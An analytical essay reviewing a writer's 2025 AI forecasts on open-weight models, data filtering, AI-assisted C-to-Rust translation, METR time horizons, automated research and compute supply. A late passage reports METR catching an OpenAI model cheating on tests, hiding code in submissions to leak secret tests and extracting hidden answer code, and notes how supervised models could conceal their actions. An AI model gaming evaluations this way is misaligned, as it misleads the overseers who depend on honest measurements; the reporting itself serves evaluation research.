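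The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and their other abilities did not suffer. They still resisted relearning the filtered subject when the researchers fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of text about it, over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had generally failed within several hundred steps.

This supports the hope in the 2023 paper that developers can make harmful fine-tuning expensive. But the longest fine-tuning run took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which a small group could afford, and the experiment doesn't show what a larger budget would achieve. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, and no defence in the study stopped every attack. Filtering probably works best for knowledge found in recognizable documents. Skill at finding software flaws overlaps so much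 with ordinary programming that a developer could hardly filter out one and keep the other.

Later work has improved on filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training with steps that pushed the model away from the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous one. Their model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a merely filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one, though this was a very small model, with one billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) ranks strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but still describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

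### Open-weight models in late 2026

Meanwhile the models have become much more capable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's developer released the weights, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

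Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months across general abilities in the first part of 2026, and its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber skills in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the source of the British estimate of four to seven months, also reports that the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The models' built-in safeguards hardly hindered the testers. On tasks that both could solve reliably, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, while a closed model of similar skill cost $12.50.

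These months are more relevant than the 12 years in the 2023 paper. That figure was an estimate of how long it would take before individuals could train something like GPT-4 alone, but nobody has to wait that long if a company publishes an equally good model within half a year. The paper was right to concentrate on downloadable weights, but the hope it expressed of having a long time to prepare now looks far too optimistic, at least for abilities that developers are willing to release.

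Open models have brought benefits too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa diagnosing cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for openness, but these examples closely match the uses expected in the 2023 paper.

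Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no common standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model's weights, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They propose that a developer should have to show a model is safe enough before opening it, with more openness for less risky models. This makes the decision depend on evaluations, which the 2023 paper described as too unreliable and too expensive to cover every model.

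### Securitization and openness

In the January 2025 essay on AI Pathways, Bradley discussed openness in terms of national security. Bradley used "securitization" to mean protecting frontier models and AI companies' secrets, above all the weights, from theft and attack, mainly to preserve America's lead. Bradley expected a conflict inside the new administration between people who wanted tighter government control over this security and people who wanted few restrictions and a strong open-source sector. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two senior technology officials, were in the second group. Bradley thought they had good arguments because frontier capabilities would probably spread anyway.

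Bradley admitted that guarding model weights achieves much less when China and open-source developers are close behind, but favoured it because it would give the United States more choices later. Bradley "strongly" believed the two views could be reconciled, and left the explanation to a future piece.

If open models are three to seven months behind, stealing the newest closed model gains a thief about that much time over waiting for a comparable open one. A government could guard the newest models closely, let open models follow, and use the months between to fix the weaknesses that the new models can exploit. This would give securitization a definite purpose without restricting open releases. But it works only if defenders can act within months, and it fails for any ability that society can't defend against at all. Washington has so far not restricted open models. According to Mozilla,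 it debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### *The Great Refactor*

In August 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) published a plan by Bradley and Girish Sastry to repair old software on a large scale. The plan concerns open-source software, the freely shared code on which companies and governments build their own systems. Much of it consists of libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other programs use. A handful of volunteers may maintain a library that runs on millions of machines.

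Many of these libraries are in C or C++, older languages in which programmers manage memory themselves. Suppose a program stores the word "bird" in memory, right next to a password. Another computer requests the word but gives its length as 40 letters. A C program that doesn't check the length will copy 40 letters, starting with "bird" and continuing through the password. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 was an error of this type in OpenSSL, a security library with five core developers. It affected at least half a million servers, and the clean-up cost an estimated $500 million or more.

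Rust, a newer language, prevents such errors. It rejects many unsafe uses of memory before the program can run, and it checks lengths like the one above while the program is running. By the estimate that Bradley and Sastry, in *The Great Refactor*, rely on, memory errors cause about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Rewriting the code by hand would take years of work by scarce experts, but AI can now do much of the translation. They want to secure 100 million lines before 2030, through a temporary non-profit organization that would work as follows:

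1. It picks libraries that much other software depends on, that have few people to look after them, and that come with good tests.
2. It uses AI to translate each library into Rust and improve its structure.
3. It checks by automated testing that the new version behaves like the old one, and then has experts review it.
4. It helps the library's maintainers and users to switch.

The budget is $98 million over five years, including $70 million for staff and $10 million for grants to maintainers. The AI costs only $1 million a year. Fifteen Rust engineers would validate the translations, so each would be responsible for more than a million lines a year, or over 5,000 every working day. Nobody can read code carefully at that rate, so the plan depends on the automated tests, and the engineers could examine only a small part of the results.

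Bradley and Sastry estimate that the project would save about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million on average, and that every vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. A memory vulnerability therefore costs $27,000 on average. They do not give the number of vulnerabilities, but savings of $2 billion imply roughly one vulnerability of any kind per thousand lines of code. With a tenth as many, the project would save about $200 million, still twice its cost. These savings all assume that people adopt the translated libraries.

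They also acknowledge that attackers would turn to other weaknesses, many organizations are slow to update, and few maintainers know Rust. This kind of translation would not have prevented the Log4j flaw of 2021, one of their own examples, because it was not a memory error, as they say in a note.

A common objection to rewriting software is that the new version can lose undocumented fixes. A strange-looking line in the old code may be there because somebody fixed a failure fifteen years ago and never wrote it down. Rust's checks don't help with this, because a program can use memory safely and still do the wrong thing.

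Results from 2026 support the objection but also suggest that the damage is often cheap to repair. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's translation tool, part of an American defence research programme that Bradley and Sastry had named as a complement to their plan. With the best model, the translations passed every test for 75 of 80 small C projects, which ranged from 150 to 3,000 lines. The researchers also translated about 112,000 lines of code for the version-control program Git, this time without using its existing tests. The result compiled as safe Rust, but some commands crashed at once. In one place the new code compared the addresses of two items instead of their contents, and elsewhere the tool had left functions unfinished. A developer working with an AI assistant got the official benchmark running, and one command giving identical results, in eight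 hours and for about $6.50 in AI charges, though most of the program remained unchecked.

The same work suggests that Bradley and Sastry's AI budget was realistic. The Git translation cost 55 cents for each of some 4,600 pieces of code, or around $2,500 in total, which is a little over two cents a line. At that price, 100 million lines would cost less than half of the $5 million they set aside. AI can also write many of the missing tests. For 68 small C libraries, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote tests that exercised 88% of the code's branches on average, at about $13 a library. The untested branches are a likely place to find code that reflects an old lesson.

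Speed is no longer much of an obstacle either. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how AI agents rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig into Rust. They translated 535,496 lines in about two days, then spent some 12 hours fixing around 1,600 compiler errors. Zig is a newer language than C, so the case is only a rough guide to old C libraries. Bun's own developers also wanted the change and ran the work themselves, whereas Bradley and Sastry want to reach libraries whose few volunteers may not have the time or the knowledge of Rust to take over a new version. Bradley and Sastry budget for only five people to help with the switch.

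## How well did Bradley foresee AI progress and the demand for compute?

The plan to translate old software depended on AI that could write code cheaply and well. Five months earlier, Bradley's essay *Glimpses of AI Progress*, published on AI Pathways in March 2025, had explained why such AI was coming. Bradley wrote it for people who work on AI policy and gave numbers and dates, so readers can check much of it.

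### The engine of progress

Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Bradley thought that a newer stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, had become the main source of progress. The model attempts a problem in mathematics or coding, a program checks the final answer, and training adjusts the weights to make the reasoning behind successful attempts more likely. Earlier methods had often graded each step of the reasoning. Bradley thought it better to grade only the result, because a model's skills are distributed so differently from a person's that the human route to an answer may not suit it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published the core idea with its R1 model. R1 learned to notice mistakes and go back, even when writing stories, which this training had not covered.

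A program can check answers exactly for only a narrow range of tasks, but Bradley argued that the check need not be exact. To check legal writing, a developer might combine specialized models with rules of thumb and format requirements. Much office work happens in a few programs such as Gmail and Google Docs, so a developer can build realistic practice versions of them and see whether the agent finished the job. This works as long as checking the work is easier than doing it. Bradley warned that the model may learn to satisfy the check and get worse at the real task.

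Bradley expected a larger pretrained model every few years, with rapid rounds of reinforcement learning in between. Bradley also expected developers to use distillation, in which a large model's outputs, and its judgements of other outputs, are used to train a smaller and cheaper one. Bradley argued that the difficulty of a junior investment bank analyst's work is roughly fixed, while the ability available at a given price keeps rising. Eventually a cheap model can do the analyst's work, even if the best models still fail at much harder tasks. As the same happens with other work across the economy, capable AI becomes cheap and widespread.

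The wide price gap between open and closed models in the British institute's hacking tests fits this well. But bills haven't shrunk as the price of each ability has fallen. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). People seem to give better models harder work, and more of it.

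Bradley summed up the theory as "the model does the eval". Once people can measure an ability robustly, they can build a benchmark for it, and developers will train models until they do well on it. Abilities that nobody can define rigorously, such as writing outstanding fiction, should lag behind. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found roughly this pattern in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, describes continued exponential gains on checkable work and weaker results on tasks that need judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where models fell short of people.

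Another of METR's tests went against Bradley's claim in the essay that building evaluations gets easier as models improve. The claim matters because the theory needs a steady supply of new evaluations. METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, and its staff found none of them useful. Models may well help with routine work such as coding the test, but people still have to decide what is worth testing.

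### Time horizons

Bradley measured progress with an idea called t-AGI, where *t* is a length of time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that could take over a remote employee's job. Before that exists, there should be systems that can do what such an employee does in 30 minutes, then in two hours, and so on. Since a model may manage two hours of programming but fail at ten minutes of a consultant's work, Bradley preferred to speak of "t-AI" and to give a separate figure for each broad field.

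METR's time horizons put this idea into practice, mostly for software. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR times skilled people on each task, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time the people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. At one point in the essay, Bradley describes a horizon as how long an agent can act on its own, which METR lists as a misunderstanding. The hours measure how difficult a task is for a person, and an agent that succeeds is usually several times faster.

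In March 2025 Bradley believed that AI could do a broad range of 10-minute tasks with 80% reliability. For software engineering and basic research reports, Bradley thought the figure was probably 30 minutes or more, and "longer still for 50% reliability". Bradley expected "these time horizons" to reach about 8 to 12 hours by mid-2026 and a full day by 2027. It is unclear whether the forecast refers to 50% or 80% reliability, and its accuracy depends on which is used. METR's headline numbers are for 50%, but Bradley's starting figures are for 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists time horizons at both levels for the following year's models.

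| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

At 50% reliability, AI passed Bradley's range before the middle of 2026. At 80%, which is the more natural reading of the forecast, the best result was well under half of the lower end. Companies also had stronger unreleased models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR judged that the best of these probably had 80% horizons of three to four hours, still below Bradley's range.

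The measurements are rough, but the likely errors do not appear large enough to make Bradley's forecast correct. METR first reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted, and its later figure is almost twice that. METR (2026) has also considered whether its 80% horizons should be about 20% higher, and found an increase of up to 50% hard to rule out. A 50% increase would give Mythos Preview a horizon of less than five hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would raise Mythos Preview's horizon to about seven hours at most.

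Bradley seems to have been nearly right about the speed of progress but wrong about the starting point. The forecast rise from 30 minutes to between 8 and 12 hours is 16- to 24-fold growth in about fifteen months. METR's 50% horizon for the best models of March 2025 was about an hour. In newer models, the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% one. If that was also true in March 2025, the real starting point was between 6 and 15 minutes, and growth from there to 3.1 hours is 12- to 31-fold. Bradley had drawn on METR's unpublished work and dozens of conversations with researchers at AI companies, who may have slightly overestimated the reliability of their own systems.

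The forecast of a full day by 2027 must mean 24 hours, since eight hours is already a working day and Bradley put it after 8 to 12. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. So at 50% reliability Bradley was right again, by a few weeks. The forecast was bold for its time. In January 2026, ten months after Bradley made it, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave 24 hours as the most likely figure for the end of 2026. By March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). At 80% reliability, the same ratio of four to ten would put the November models at three to seven hours, so on that reading Bradley will probably miss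 this date too.

### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear standard of success. METR compares the people who do them to new hires or freelancers, who know only what they are told about the project, and warns that agents do worse on messier work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

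The companies' internal figures suggest that the gap is very large. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, so their 50% horizon on this work is probably a few hours, not 27. The gap is even larger at 80%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the companies' data with a popular extrapolation that translates scores from many benchmarks into METR's horizons to get 26.7 hours for September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's own figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

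These minutes are surprisingly close to Bradley's estimate for March 2025, but that doesn't mean nothing has improved since. People inside the companies now give agents difficult research work in large, unfamiliar codebases. Some requests may also be impossible or too vague to satisfy, and if more than a fifth are, no model could reach 80% success at any task length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison.

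Still, Bradley cared about time horizons because of what they would mean for ordinary jobs, and on that question the essay was too optimistic. Its conclusion predicts 24-hour agents for "many common tasks", perhaps in mid to late 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A research group's work is harder than much office work, so other employers might well be easier to satisfy.

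### The automated researcher

Bradley thought people still underestimated one huge driver of progress, AI that does AI research. If such AI found better ways to train AI, the next version could find more, and so on. In March 2025, Bradley believed the leading companies were on track to have "the first fully automated researcher prototypes" by the end of that year.

This forecast was wrong unless "prototype" is read very loosely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The intern can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still direct it, choose what to study and judge which results are worth pursuing. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, more than two years after Bradley's date.

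Bradley was more careful about what automation would do to the pace of research. Research teams at AI companies usually have many more ideas than chips to test them on. An AI that writes code instantly would not fix that shortage. It would need better ideas than the company's own researchers to make better use of the chips, and Bradley thought this unlikely in the short term. Automating the engineering might therefore give research a large boost, but only once.

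Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for engineering and five for running experiments. If AI makes the engineering 1.8 times faster, the project takes 7.8 weeks. A second speedup of the same size brings it down to 6.5 weeks. Each further speedup saves less time, because the experiments still take five weeks.

The factor of 1.8 comes from a small trial in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR gave each participant eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus group got in eight. The models came out about four months apart, so the boost from automated engineering is coming in several large steps.

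The choice of task also shows a weakness in Bradley's argument. A faster fine-tuning program lets a team run more experiments on the same chips, so good engineering shortens the other five weeks too. Bradley listed such work, including improving the low-level code that runs on the chips, among the first things automated researchers could take on, but still counted the supply of compute as a separate limit. Because the two are connected, the ceiling on the boost is higher than the simple calculation suggests, though there may still be one, since a program can only be made so efficient.

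Evidence from inside the companies in autumn 2026 is mixed. METR examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's scores on an index of benchmarks had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of this speedup but lacked decisive evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development overall, although AI had automated parts of it. About 88% of code changes at Google still needed a person to steer or contribute.

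Google's result is what one would expect from Bradley's argument about bottlenecks. Anthropic's is harder to interpret, because a one-time boost and the start of a feedback loop would look the same after one year. After a one-time boost, progress would continue at about twice the old speed, whereas in a feedback loop it would keep accelerating. Another year or two of measurements should show which is happening, provided that someone outside the companies can see them.

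Bradley had anticipated that problem. The essay predicted that companies would guard information about the speed of their automated research, and suggested that they report some of it to the White House's science office. OpenAI and Google have since published more than Bradley expected. Anthropic gave METR a good deal of access, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable fear, and a good argument for Bradley's idea of confidential reports to government.

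### Can more compute supervise stronger AI?

People cannot easily tell whether an automated researcher's work is sound if they cannot follow it. This is the problem of scalable oversight, and some people regard it as a reason not to build AI that surpasses humans. Bradley was "more optimistic" because models give better answers when they can use more compute to produce them. A developer might therefore keep control of a strong model by giving a weaker supervising model enough extra compute.

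This would probably help where checking just takes effort. A supervisor with more compute can read the whole record of an agent's actions, rerun its tests and look for contradictions. Extra compute helps much less if the supervisor has no reliable standard to check against. Bradley gave the reason earlier in the same essay, warning that in reinforcement learning a language model used alone as the judge, without anything firmer to ground its verdicts, "will usually fail to scale". A supervising model has the same problem whenever nobody knows the right answer, which is common in research. The model being supervised can also use extra compute, including to hide what it has done.

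METR's attempt to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 illustrates the difficulty, even on tasks that a program can score. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR (2026) reports that the model hid code in its intermediate submissions in one task to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and human reviewers, but the final measurement depended on how it counted the cheating the reviewers found. Metavert reports a 50% horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. More compute might have uncovered further cheating, but it would not have shown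 what the model could have done honestly in those attempts.

### How many agents can the chips run?

Bradley expected demand for agents to exceed the world's supply of compute for a couple of years. He imagined an agent that could do an hour of common office work, and assumed that it would be about as large as DeepSeek's r1 and need a $300,000 server with eight advanced Nvidia chips. If the United States had about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2025, it could run 125,000 of these agents day and night, or a million if distillation eventually let each agent run on one chip.

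Bradley then applied the same method to Stargate, OpenAI's planned $500 billion data centre project, and got about 3.1 million agents by 2029. But at the quoted price of $300,000 a server, $500 billion buys only about 1.7 million servers. The essay's other figure for Stargate, 25 million agents on single chips, implies a price of $20,000 a chip, or $160,000 for eight. Dividing $500 billion by $160,000 gives 3.1 million, so Bradley seems to have used this lower price instead of the quoted server price, without saying so. Both estimates also assume that the whole budget goes on computers, leaving nothing for buildings, cooling or power supply.

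The error is small compared with the effect of batching, which Bradley mentioned but left out of the estimate. To produce each piece of a word, a server has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes up much of the time. It can then use those weights for many customers' requests at once with little delay. If each server handled 32 agents at once, Bradley's 125,000 agents would become four million. Long tasks reduce the advantage, because each agent needs memory for everything it has read and done so far, but the true number of agents per server is almost certainly well above one. Bradley therefore called the estimate "a very loose lower bound".

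The numbers may also be larger than Bradley suggested, because an agent running all week works 168 hours, more than four times as long as a full-time employee, and METR finds that agents finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. If they were reliable enough, a million agents could do the work of many millions of employees. However, Bradley also wondered whether the best arrangement might be a swarm of agents working on different parts of one task. OpenAI says that its researchers often run several agent sessions at once, and a bill of $23,000 a day means that some of them use a lot of compute.

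The calculation gives only a minimum for supply, so it cannot show that demand would exceed the actual supply. Bradley's better evidence was how companies were behaving in early 2025, when OpenAI limited even customers who paid $200 a month to 120 requests a month to Deep Research, its agent for writing reports. The bills of 2026 confirm that demand among heavy users is enormous, but not that other customers went without compute. The worry about a shortage has spread. In an AI newsletter, Clark summarized an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that compute could become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years, pricing out trivial uses such as short AI-made videos. Patel, like Bradley, expects the shortage to be temporary, though Patel's remedy is robots that build the chip supply chain and Bradley's is mainly better chips and smaller models.

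Bradley ended by promising a second essay, "coming soon", on compute as the main way for the United States to secure an economic advantage over China. The first essay suggests that this advantage would be greatest while agents are scarce and expensive, because the country with more chips can put more agents to work and export controls on chips have their greatest effect. Once distillation has made the same abilities cheap, a rival needs far fewer chips to match them, and the advantage shrinks to the tasks that only the newest and largest models can do.
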